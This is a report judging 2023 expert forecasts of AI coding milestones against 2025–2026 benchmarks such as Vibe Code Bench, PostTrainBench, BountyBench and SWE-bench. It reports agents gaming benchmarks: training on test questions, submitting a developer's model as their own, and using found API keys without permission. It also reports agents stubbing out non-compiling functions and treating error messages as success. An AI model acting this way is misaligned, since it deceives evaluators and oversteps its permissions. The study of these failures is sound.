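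| Secrets | The provider's secret key appears nowhere in the code sent to the browser |
| Deployment | The site starts on a clean server from the agent's own files |

Stripe has a test mode, so a judge can run all of these checks without moving any money.

### Why "no more input" and "secure" are the hard conditions

Under the survey question, a person can't look at the site, point out what is wrong and ask again, as people who build sites with coding agents usually do. The agent has to find its own mistakes and choose a sensible interpretation of any unclear specification without asking. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) instead tests agents on requests that leave things out, and the agents improve their work over several rounds. If a person gives new instructions in those later rounds, success there wouldn't count.

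Security is hard for a different reason, which is that a site can work perfectly for every honest customer and still be easy to rob. Suppose a shop sells a shirt for $20. The backend could get the price in either of these ways:

```python
# Unsafe: the browser supplies the price
amount = request.json["amount"]

# Safer: the server looks the price up
amount = PRICES[request.json["product_id"]]
```

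Both versions charge an ordinary customer $20. With the first version, an attacker can edit the request before it leaves the browser and buy the shirt for 50 cents. If the backend doesn't check that a webhook really came from the provider, an attacker can also send a fake one and get an order marked as paid. A tester who follows the normal steps wouldn't notice either problem.

### Whole applications from a written specification

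Earlier tests of website building often measured only appearance. *Asuka-Bench* describes several that gave a model a screenshot and compared the page it produced with the original. WebGen-Bench, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from written instructions instead. According to *WebGen-Agent* (2025), the benchmark has 101 instructions and 647 test cases, which an AI agent runs on the finished sites. *WebGen-R1* (2026), which compares 15 leading models on this benchmark, counts a site as functional if it passes checks such as clicking buttons and submitting forms. A payment website should pass checks like these, but passing them doesn't show that a site can take a payment.

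*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the survey's task. It contains 100 specifications, written in the language of a non-technical customer, for applications such as a habit tracker, a parking reservation service and a purchase approval tool. The agent gets up to five hours, a terminal and a browser, and works without human help. Reviewers checked that every tested feature was in the specification or clearly followed from it, so an agent should seldom fail because it lacked information.

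A second AI agent then uses the finished application as a customer would. Each application has 6 to 23 workflows, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and the application's score is the share of its workflows that pass.

Nineteen of the 100 applications need payments through Stripe, and nine of those are in the half that Tran and colleagues used for their main results. They scored the two that need only payments separately from the seven that also need email, and the last column below combines those scores.

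| Model | All 50 applications | 37 with no outside service | 9 with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | 71.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | 63.6% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 38.4% | 5.6% |
| Average of 16 models | 29.5% | 34.2% | 12.8% |

A model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it builds payment websites. GPT-5.3-Codex ranked first on the whole benchmark, but it scored almost two thirds lower on applications that had to take payments, where Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Nine payment applications are too few for a firm ranking. They may also be harder in other ways, and a workflow can fail because of a login or an email rather than the payment.

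The 61.8% figure is the average share of workflows that passed, not the share of applications that worked. The five best models built 250 applications in total, of which only 8.8% passed every workflow and 12.8% passed none. If failures had been spread at random, fewer than one application in 200 would have passed every workflow, so an application that passes one workflow is more likely to pass others. The average workflow has about 11 steps and can pass with one step wrong, so even an application with a perfect score could make mistakes, such as charging the wrong amount in a shop.

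The scores look reasonably trustworthy. In a check on 18 applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the AI tester that Tran and colleagues chose, agreed with human reviewers on 86% of steps, while the reviewers agreed with one another on 89% to 94%. The choice of tester matters a great deal, though. GPT-5.2 agreed with the same reviewers only 36% of the time.

Models that used their browser more often to test each application tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26 times per application and scored 53.5%, while the related GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9 times and scored 37.9%. The correlation doesn't show that testing caused the higher scores, but *WebGen-Agent* offers some evidence that testing helps. Its agent, which relies on feedback from screenshots and from trying out the site, did significantly better on WebGen-Bench than three other coding agents. When no person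 reports problems, an agent finds them mainly through this kind of testing.

Tran and colleagues told the models which programming tools to use, gave them detailed advice on configuration and supplied a working test connection to Stripe. All of this help came before the work began, so it fits the survey's wording, though most customers' specifications would provide less.

### Connecting a site to Stripe

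Stripe published its own benchmark in March 2026. Liang and Ho, in *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, describe 11 programming environments, each with existing code, a database and keys for Stripe's test mode. Some tasks involve only the backend, such as moving to a new version of Stripe's software. Others also involve the frontend and require the agent to make a test purchase in a browser. Automated tests check the finished software, and some search Stripe's records for a matching payment.

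Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the four tasks that combined frontend and backend. One of these tasks was to replace an old card form with Stripe's current checkout page. In one run, the agent completed its test purchase with Stripe's digital wallet, although nobody had told it which payment method to use. GPT-5.2 had the highest average, 73%, on two sets of exercises about particular Stripe features.

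These scores are much higher than those for payment applications in Vibe Code Bench, even though the models are slightly older. The most likely reason is that the agents started with an existing site, and building the site is a large part of the survey's task. The two benchmarks also score success differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to start from scratch.

Some of the failures Liang and Ho describe would matter a lot if no person were watching the agent. After upgrading a site, some agents tested it with a customer who didn't exist and took the resulting error message as proof that the site worked. More careful agents created test data first. In another case, an agent clicked the wrong part of the checkout page and could no longer type into the form. Refreshing the page would have fixed the problem, but the agent gave up.

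Liang and Ho count a mostly correct integration as a failure because "payments require 100% accuracy". That standard is sensible for a business but harsh for judging the forecast, since human developers also make mistakes and the survey didn't ask for perfection.

Others at Stripe describe agents' abilities differently. Banna, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, calls agents "fully capable of independently writing code" and connecting it to services like Stripe's. His evidence includes a usage figure: agents now make 70% of certain requests through Stripe's command-line tool. That figure shows that people use agents for this work, but not how often the result is right or how much help the agents had. In Stripe's *Reading the signals*, an adviser who reviews large customers' integrations describes agents quickly building a payment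 flow that works in a demonstration. The adviser still finds gaps, because the software can move money without handling it as the business intended.

Stripe's *Developer keynote* says that agents consistently recommend an older and needlessly complicated way of taking payments. They probably learned it from old documentation and forum posts. A site built that way can still work, so this doesn't count against the milestone, but the extra complexity gives an agent more to get wrong.

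### Whether the backends are secure

Neither benchmark shows whether the security condition was met. Tran and colleagues did not look for security vulnerabilities, and Liang and Ho report whether integrations work but do not report any attempts to break into them.

In 14.8% of the failed workflows in Vibe Code Bench, the application stopped a user from doing something the specification allowed, most often because the rules about who could read or change which data were badly configured. The tests catch rules that are too strict because a legitimate user gets stuck, but they may miss rules loose enough to let a customer read other people's orders, since those rules don't block any legitimate user.

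*BaxBench* (2025) tests security directly. Its 392 tasks combine 28 kinds of backend with 14 programming frameworks, and it measures correctness and security separately. Of the 11 models tested, even the most capable rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure. These results are from February 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best models do now. They also cover only backends.

The security result is the oldest of the three and the one a strict verdict depends on most. Agents have become much better at writing software since early 2025, and the code they write may also have become more secure. But a model can get better at building a working shop without getting better at protecting it from attackers, because ordinary functional tests don't check for security.

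### Whether agents had met the milestone by October 2026

On a lenient reading, an agent has to build a site from a specification and take a test payment, without help and without obvious mistakes such as publishing the secret key. This was probably feasible by March 2026. Vibe Code Bench shows that agents could build complete applications from specifications, and Stripe's benchmark shows that they could get a payment through a working site. Neither publication describes a new payment website that passed every check, so this verdict combines their results. That inference is fairly safe because the survey question was only about feasibility.

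The evidence appeared in March 2026, but agents may have built a simple payment site earlier. Commercial tools for building whole applications, such as Replit Agent and Lovable, were already available. A demonstration chosen by a company would be weak evidence of what its tool usually does, but one working site would be enough to satisfy the lenient reading.

On a strict reading, the forecast is met only if most attempts produce a site that passes all the checks in the earlier table and withstands a competent attempt to cheat or break into it. No published result shows this. The low scores from March 2026 don't show that current models would fail, because the leading labs have released stronger models since then.

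| Reading | Verdict in October 2026 | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: a working site that takes a test payment | Probably met by March 2026 | 1.6 years if the 50% date is October 2027, 2.6 years if it is October 2028 |
| Strict: reliable and secure sites | Not shown | None can be claimed yet |

On the lenient reading, the lead is at most 2.8 years, because the 50% date is no later than the end of 2028. It could be well under a year if that date is close to the Python date. By the illustrative curves, success by March 2026 had a 19% to 27% chance, so it was about as surprising as Codex in 2021.

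On the strict reading, the forecast isn't late either. Researchers gave even odds that the task would be feasible by 2028, and a success in 2027 or 2028 would fit that well. The survey defines a task as feasible if a leading lab could build the system within a year, so a demonstration before October 2027 could mean that the task is feasible now.

A better test could reuse the 19 payment specifications in Vibe Code Bench, adding workflows for declined cards and repeated webhooks. Security specialists could then attack each finished site, for example by changing prices in the browser or sending fake payment notices. A current agent would meet the strict reading of the forecast if its sites passed every check in at least half of its attempts, and preferably 80%.

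## Judging the forecasts for fine-tuning models, patching security flaws and replicating papers

The 2023 survey also covered tasks closer to AI research and security engineering than to ordinary programming. Respondents gave AI an even chance of fine-tuning a language model by 2028, of finding and patching a security flaw by 2033, and of replicating a machine-learning paper by about 2035. Agents had clearly fine-tuned models by March 2026, and automated systems had probably found and patched a real flaw by August 2025. It is still unclear whether agents can replicate papers.

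### What researchers expected

None of these tasks allows a person to help once the work has begun.

| Task | What the AI gets | What it has to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One sentence | Download an open language model and fine-tune it to score higher on a benchmark chosen in advance | By 2028 |
| Patching | One sentence | Find and fix a security flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users | By October 2033 |
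| Replication | A paper from a leading machine-learning conference | Replicate the study to the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | About October 2035 |

Only the replication date comes with a number of years, which Grace and colleagues give as 12. Fine-tuning comes 18th of the 39 tasks on their chart, four places after the payment website, so its date falls between the website's and the end of 2028. Patching comes 33rd and is the last of the tasks with an even chance within ten years, so its date is probably 2032 or 2033. (A separate task, running a new study and writing the paper, came out at 19 years.)

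The later dates are less reliable than they look. Adamczewski plotted the raw answers for retail salesperson, which comes directly after patching on the same chart. The median answer among people asked for probabilities was a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while about 85% of people asked for a year named 2043 or earlier. The aggregate date for retail salespeople therefore combines two groups who disagreed widely, and the answers about patching may be just as divided.

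The forecasts are also hard to refute because their dates are so far off. Stretching the gamma curve used earlier for Python to reach 50% after ten years gives a 9% chance of AI patching security flaws by October 2026, and stretching it to twelve years gives a 7% chance of AI replicating papers by then. Success at either task by now would be a bigger surprise than Codex was in 2021, but failure would be almost no evidence about whether the forecasts are accurate.

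### Fine-tuning a model in ten hours

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning a GPT model on Python code. In the survey, researchers forecast when an AI will be able to do this kind of work by itself. The standard for success is low, because any improvement on the chosen benchmark counts, even if the model gets worse at everything else.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this. Each coding agent had to improve a base model's score on a given benchmark. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. The agent got ten hours, internet access and one H100, a powerful graphics processor, but no training data, starter code or recommended settings. The test covered all 28 combinations of four small base models and seven benchmarks.

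In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B model on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Before training the model, the agent tested it on 20 of the problems, and the model solved none. The agent then searched the web for programming exercises, gathered about 203,000 training examples, and wrote a filter to remove any that contained the names of HumanEval's functions.

The agent's first attempt at training would have taken almost 15 hours, but it hit a time limit after less than six. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training. When the new model failed to load, the agent found that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. This model solved 28.7% of the problems in the agent's own check, and a final round with 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude, plus less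 than $30 for the processor.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall results in March 2026. These are its averages across the four base models:

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | After the agent's training | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Python (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
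| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, which is enough to meet the survey's criterion. It is less clear how much the models learned. The base models scored low partly because they didn't answer in the required format. On the science questions, for instance, they did much worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, beat the agent's training on four benchmarks, though two of those differences are tiny.

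The clearest gain was in function calling, where a model has to turn a request into a correctly written command for another program. It also has a large effect on the average. The weight of each benchmark is proportional to

1 / (developer's score − base model's score)

so a benchmark counts for more when the developer's own training gained fewer points on it. Function calling gets only about 7% of the weight under this rule, yet it produced about a third of the agent's overall gain.

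On a few combinations, agents beat the developer's version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own release. This comparison favors the agent because it had a single target, while Google was training a general assistant. Another agent got the same model to 33% on the science questions, compared with 31% for Google's version. Rank and colleagues call this a substantial gain, but a two-point difference on a few hundred questions could easily be due to chance.

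GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking failed to improve their models, ending up at or slightly below the base average. The software around a model also mattered. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex tool but 7.7%, hardly better than no training, in the open-source alternative OpenCode.

### Agents that cheated on the benchmark

Some agents trained their model on the test questions. Others downloaded the version the developer had already trained and submitted it as their own work. This is much like answering the quicksort question with Python's built-in sort. Agents also found API keys (passwords for paid online services) and used them without permission to generate training data.

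Rank and colleagues used a language model as a judge to check each run for test questions in the training data and for swapped models. A run that failed the check received the base model's score. This keeps cheating out of the averages only if the judge detects it, and an agent that trains on reworded test questions may be hard to catch. Opus 4.5's filter has the same weakness, because it looked for function names and would have missed a renamed problem. The judge also checked only for those two violations, so using someone else's API key apparently carried no penalty.

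Undetected cheating could change the ranking of the agents, but it is unlikely to change the verdict on the forecast, because the survey question requires only one improvement made without cheating. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each raised function-calling scores from 1.5% to over 50% on average, and it would be surprising if all of those gains came from cheating that the judge missed.

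### When agents could fine-tune a model

Later agents have done better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores for three of the four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B's average from 4.5% to 36.5%. The developer's version scores 44.8%, so the agent achieved about four fifths of the developer's gain. In March, Opus 4.6 had achieved a little over a third, but that figure covers all four models, so the two aren't directly comparable. The improvement is probably still real. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developer's version on function calling (93.5% against 84.0%), and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 both beat it on health advice. But Kimi K3 scored zero on function calling, the same as the untrained model, so even strong agents can fail at a task that others do well.

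Researchers are also building systems specifically for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that give the agent a fixed routine for finding data, training and recording what worked. It adds a way to generate many practice tasks, so that a model can learn the skill instead of relying on the routine. General-purpose coding agents had already met the survey's low standard without these systems.

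The remaining objection is that the survey allows one sentence of instructions, while Rank and colleagues also supplied rules, a timer and a program for measuring the score. A sentence naming the model and the benchmark would probably have been enough, because the rules mostly restrict the agent, and the agents wrote programs more complicated than the scoring one.

The fine-tuning milestone was therefore met by March 2026, when the results appeared. It was probably feasible earlier, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised the average HumanEval score from 12.8% to 23.0%, although each combination was run only once. An agent may have succeeded even before that, since the *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, a group that tests what AI agents can do, includes an exercise in fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions.

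### Finding a security flaw and fixing it

The patching task combines finding a security flaw and fixing it, two jobs of very different difficulty. Finding a flaw means searching a large body of code for a mistake its developers missed, without knowing whether there is one. Fixing it means removing the flaw without breaking anything else.

*BountyBench* (2025) measures the two separately. According to the Stanford AI Lab, it uses 25 open-source systems whose owners pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and 40 flaws that had earned such a payment. In one exercise, the agent has to find a flaw without being told what it is, and in another it has to patch a specific flaw. (A third exercise, on attacking the systems, doesn't bear on the forecast.)

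Agents could usually fix a flaw when told which one to fix. OpenAI's Codex tool patched 90% of the flaws with either of two models, and Claude Code patched 87.5%. Agents were much worse at finding flaws. Menders, in a Stanford student report on the project from spring 2025, reports a best score of 5%, or 2 flaws out of 40. The models are now more than a year old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the gap between finding and patching shows why a high patching score isn't enough to settle the survey question.

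A low success rate isn't necessarily an obstacle, because the survey lets the AI choose the project and the flaw. If an agent finds 5% of flaws and patches 90% of those, it completes both jobs 4.5% of the time. Over 40 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.045)^40 ≈ 84%

As with Codex's 100 attempts, a person or a program has to identify the successful one. An agent that submits 40 reports, of which one or two are right, mostly creates extra work for the people who run the project.

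That has happened in practice. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices, has a mailing list for security reports. The developer Willy Tarreau, in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in April, recalled that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and around ten a week over the past year. He attributed the increase to "AI slop", or worthless machine-written reports.

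Yet AI has also helped people find real problems. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, usually gets a new version in September, but version 19 came out two months late. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, says the main reason was the number of issues the team had to address after AI-assisted vulnerability reports. PostgreSQL and Linux both have far more users than the survey's threshold of 100,000. However, these cases don't show how much the people who sent the reports contributed, and the projects' own developers had to deal with the reported problems.

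### Systems that do both jobs

The strongest candidate for an earlier success is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems searched open-source software for flaws and wrote patches, with no human help while they ran. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so the contest was more like an exam than the survey's task is. But the systems also found some real flaws and wrote patches for some of them.

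Planted flaws are a weaker test than unplanted ones because the organisers can make them easier or harder to find than real flaws. To meet the milestone, a single system must have found and correctly patched an unplanted flaw in a project with over 100,000 users. This probably happened, since the contest used popular software, but it is a narrower claim than the competition's headline results.

Google has separate systems for finding and patching security flaws. Big Sleep has found real flaws in widely used software, including the database SQLite. CodeMender writes patches, which Google's researchers review before sending them to a project. The review is sensible because a bad patch can break software that many people depend on, but it makes CodeMender weaker evidence for a forecast that rules out human input. The AI has arguably done the whole job if reviewers only approve its patches, but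 not if they choose among patches or send some back for changes.

On a lenient reading, the patching milestone was probably met in August 2025, about seven or eight years before the 50% date. That would be the largest lead of any of the software tasks, and on the illustrative curve the chance of success by then was only 4%. Much of the surprise may come from the question combined with the survey's definition of "feasible", which together make one flaw in one large project enough. Respondents may instead have imagined a system that could find a flaw in any project they named.

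A stricter judge would choose the projects in advance and count only patches that the maintainers accepted without human edits. Neither the competition nor the reports about Linux and PostgreSQL show how often a system could meet that standard.

### What PaperBench measures

Replicating a machine-learning paper means repeating its experiments to check its results. The survey uses the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which invites participants to test a published paper's central claims and write a report. They may start from the original authors' code, and they don't have to reproduce every number. A careful report that a claim failed to hold up is also a good result.

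The best-known test of agents on replicating papers is *PaperBench* (2025), from OpenAI. An agent must read a paper, write the code for its experiments from scratch and run them. A marking scheme divides each paper into smaller and smaller parts, down to requirements that are either met or not. The papers' authors helped to check these schemes, and a language model marks the agent's work.

Each requirement scores 1 or 0 and has a weight. The score for a larger part is the weighted average of the parts inside it:

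score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Partial credit of this kind helps track progress, because an agent that gets further through a paper scores higher even if it never finishes, but it is less useful for judging a yes-or-no forecast. Suppose a paper has one main experiment, worth half the marks, and two minor ones. Within each experiment, half the marks are for writing the code, a quarter for running it, and a quarter for getting results that match the paper.

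| Agent | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | Writes and runs the code for all three experiments, but none of the results match | 75% |
| Second agent | Reproduces the main experiment completely and skips the other two | 50% |

The second agent has replicated the paper's central result, while the first has a higher score but has not replicated anything. The first agent might have found that the paper is wrong, but it might just as easily have made a mistake in its own code, and the score doesn't show which happened. A report for the Reproducibility Challenge would be expected to investigate this.

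A cheaper version of the test, called Code-Dev, is even further from the survey's question. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains that Code-Dev grades the code without running it or checking any results. In the example above, the first agent's code would get full credit. A high score on Code-Dev shows that an agent can turn a description of a method into plausible code, which is only the first stage of a replication.

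OpenAI also had people with a background in machine learning spend a couple of days trying to replicate some of the papers. They outscored the agents of early 2025 but fell far short of full marks, so a perfect score is an unreasonable standard for the forecast. A more useful finding is that the agents in PaperBench improved little after the first hour, which is why *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* limited its agents to an hour. A real replication can take weeks.

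### Whether agents can replicate a paper now

Those agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their failures are poor evidence about agents in late 2026. PostTrainBench gives some reason to think that agents have at least become more persistent. Opus 4.5 kept working for more than nine hours, recovered from a failed training run, and fixed a loading error by itself. Finding data, training a model and measuring the result are also a large part of the work behind many machine-learning papers.

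But an agent in PostTrainBench can try anything that might raise the score and check whether it did. An agent that replicates a paper has to use the paper's method, even where the description leaves out details, and has no score to guide it. It may also need far more computing power than one processor can provide in ten hours.

Whether an agent can replicate a paper depends heavily on the paper. Current agents can probably rerun a paper's published code for a small experiment and confirm the main result, and the Reproducibility Challenge permits this approach. However, the survey's wording, "Given a study published at a leading machine learning conference", suggests that the AI must be able to replicate whatever study it is given. No published result seems to show agents doing that reliably, and a partial score on a marking scheme doesn't show it either.

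In a fair test, an agent would write a report on each paper in a random sample of conference papers too new to be in the model's training data. Reviewers for the Reproducibility Challenge could then judge these reports alongside human ones without knowing which were which. If at least half of the agent's reports met the challenge's standard, the milestone would have been met years early. Until someone runs a test like this, we can't say whether the forecast was too late or too early.

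| Task and reading | 50% date | Earliest defensible success | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | By the end of 2028 | March 2026 | 1.6 years if the 50% date is October 2027, 2.6 years if it is October 2028 |
| Patching, lenient: one real flaw found and fixed | Probably 2032 or 2033 | August 2025, tentatively | About 7 to 8 years |
| Patching, strict: projects chosen in advance, patches accepted unedited | Probably 2032 or 2033 | Unresolved | None can be claimed yet |
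| Replication | About October 2035 | Unresolved | None can be claimed yet |

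## What coding agents do now, and how later forecasts fared

Like quicksort, a HumanEval problem can usually be solved in a few lines of Python. By 2026, coding agents were changing programs of hundreds of thousands of lines, and one engineer had used them to translate an entire program of that size into another programming language. Agents' code often passes its tests but can still be poorly written. Forecasts made after 2023 sometimes underestimated this progress and sometimes overestimated it.

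### Fixing a bug in an existing program

The best-known test of this kind of work is *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. The model gets the issue and the project as it was before the change, and must write its own change. In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 45 of the problems (1.96%).

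One problem comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checks each new username against a pattern of permitted characters, and the pattern wrongly accepted names with a line break at the end. The developers fixed this by changing the pattern's last symbol:

```python
# Before
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'

# After
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

In Python, `$` matches either the very end of the text or the point just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only the very end.

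An agent would probably start by searching the project for the username check. It would find two copies of the pattern, one for plain English letters and one for other alphabets, and both need the change. It might then confirm the bug with a short script that tries a name containing a line break. After editing the two lines, it would run the script again, then the project's tests. The software around the language model carries out each command and adds the output to the text the model works from.

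A grading program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one set of tests that failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and another set that already passed and should still pass, which catches changes that break something else. If any test fails, the problem counts as unsolved.

The fixes are short. In the sample used for METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the developers' own changes averaged about 17 lines. Most of the difficulty is in finding the right lines in a large project and changing them without breaking anything else.

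### From 2% to 81%

OpenAI found that some of the original problems were unfair, for instance because the tests rejected correct fixes. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the top score was 55.0% until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7%. By the end of 2025 the top score was 80.9%. The rise from 2% to 80.9% slightly exaggerates the progress, because the later scores are on a set with fewer unfair problems.

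A score of 80.9% may be close to the highest a model could fairly get. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

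That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If the other 418 are sound, a model that solved all of those and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, but its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

Some models have passed faulty problems anyway, which suggests that they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting, `edit_only`, that isn't in the issue, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the detail that Django added a setting of that name around version 4.1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username fix shown above when OpenAI gave it little more than the problem's identification number. Codex and quicksort raised the same difficulty, but it is worse here because the answers come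 from well-known public projects.

OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI later reported that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it audited that benchmark too.

### How long a task an agent can handle

Percentages become less useful as models approach the top of a benchmark. METR instead measures how long a task is by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. A simplified version of the curve relating success to length is

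chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon. A model with a horizon of four hours would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. (METR also fits how steeply the curve falls, so these percentages vary by model.) The times refer to people, and the model may finish much faster.

METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate where success drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time, and it has few that hard. If a set had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would raise the model's score on those five by 20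 percentage points.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. It is shorter, and so easier to measure. For Mythos Preview it was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). An agent with those two horizons can often complete a task that would take a person two working days, but it is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

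### Half a million lines in eleven days

The largest project described in detail is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude agents to translate 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days in May 2026. As many as 64 agents worked at once, and the translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

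Sumner, who created Bun, spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, and two others that saw only the result, and were told to assume it was wrong, looked for mistakes. Another agent then corrected them. The first complete version didn't compile, and sorting out the dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. They then worked through Bun's tests until all passed.

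Sumner supervised throughout and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. When told to make the code compile, some agents replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. Others wrote long comments to justify dubious workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within hours.

This is more than 70,000 times the scale of quicksort, but the agents had an exceptionally good specification. The Zig code determined what each part should do, and the tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. The Linux test suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Few projects start with a specification this detailed, and a customer who wants a payment website wouldn't have one. The port is strong evidence that agents can translate a large program under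 supervision, but much weaker evidence that they can design one.

The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the port and broke afterwards, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Python has a similar trap:

```python
assert add_to_reload_list(file) == expected_position
```

This line adds a file to a list and checks its position. But Python's optimised mode skips every `assert`, so the file never gets added. In Bun, the equivalent mistake broke a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it, but only in the released version, not the testing one.

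Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. His claim that three engineers would have needed a year is also only an estimate. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the new version is in real use. He found Bun 1.4.0, which had not yet had a regular release, in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

### Whether the code is efficient, concise and readable

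The Python milestone called for code that is "concise, efficient, human-readable" as well as correct. METR's study comes closest to testing this on real projects. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one. For each pull request, they decided whether they would merge it and, if not, whether the main reason was that it didn't work, broke other code or was of poor quality. Poor quality included verbose code and code that ignored the project's conventions.

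The same maintainers would have merged only 68% of a sample of human changes that their projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score.

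Some of those changes were rejected because they did not properly fix the issue, rather than for style. The models also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and its improvement over Claude Opus 4 was mostly in code quality. Current models may well do better. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems.

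*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. They nearly did so in the tenth month, and by then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The estimated effect of AI hardly changed when He and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, so the extra output wasn't just rejected work.

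The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is encouraging evidence that the code works, although a flat rate on twice as many changes still means about twice as many reversals. It is weaker evidence that the code is readable, because developers rarely reverse a working change just for being hard to follow.

The company's reviewers were also checking less. Each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, automated reviews soon covered more of them than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Some badly written code may therefore have gone unnoticed. The pull requests also grew larger, which could reflect wordier code or more ambitious changes. The additional pull requests included proportionally more new features, which is consistent with more ambitious changes.

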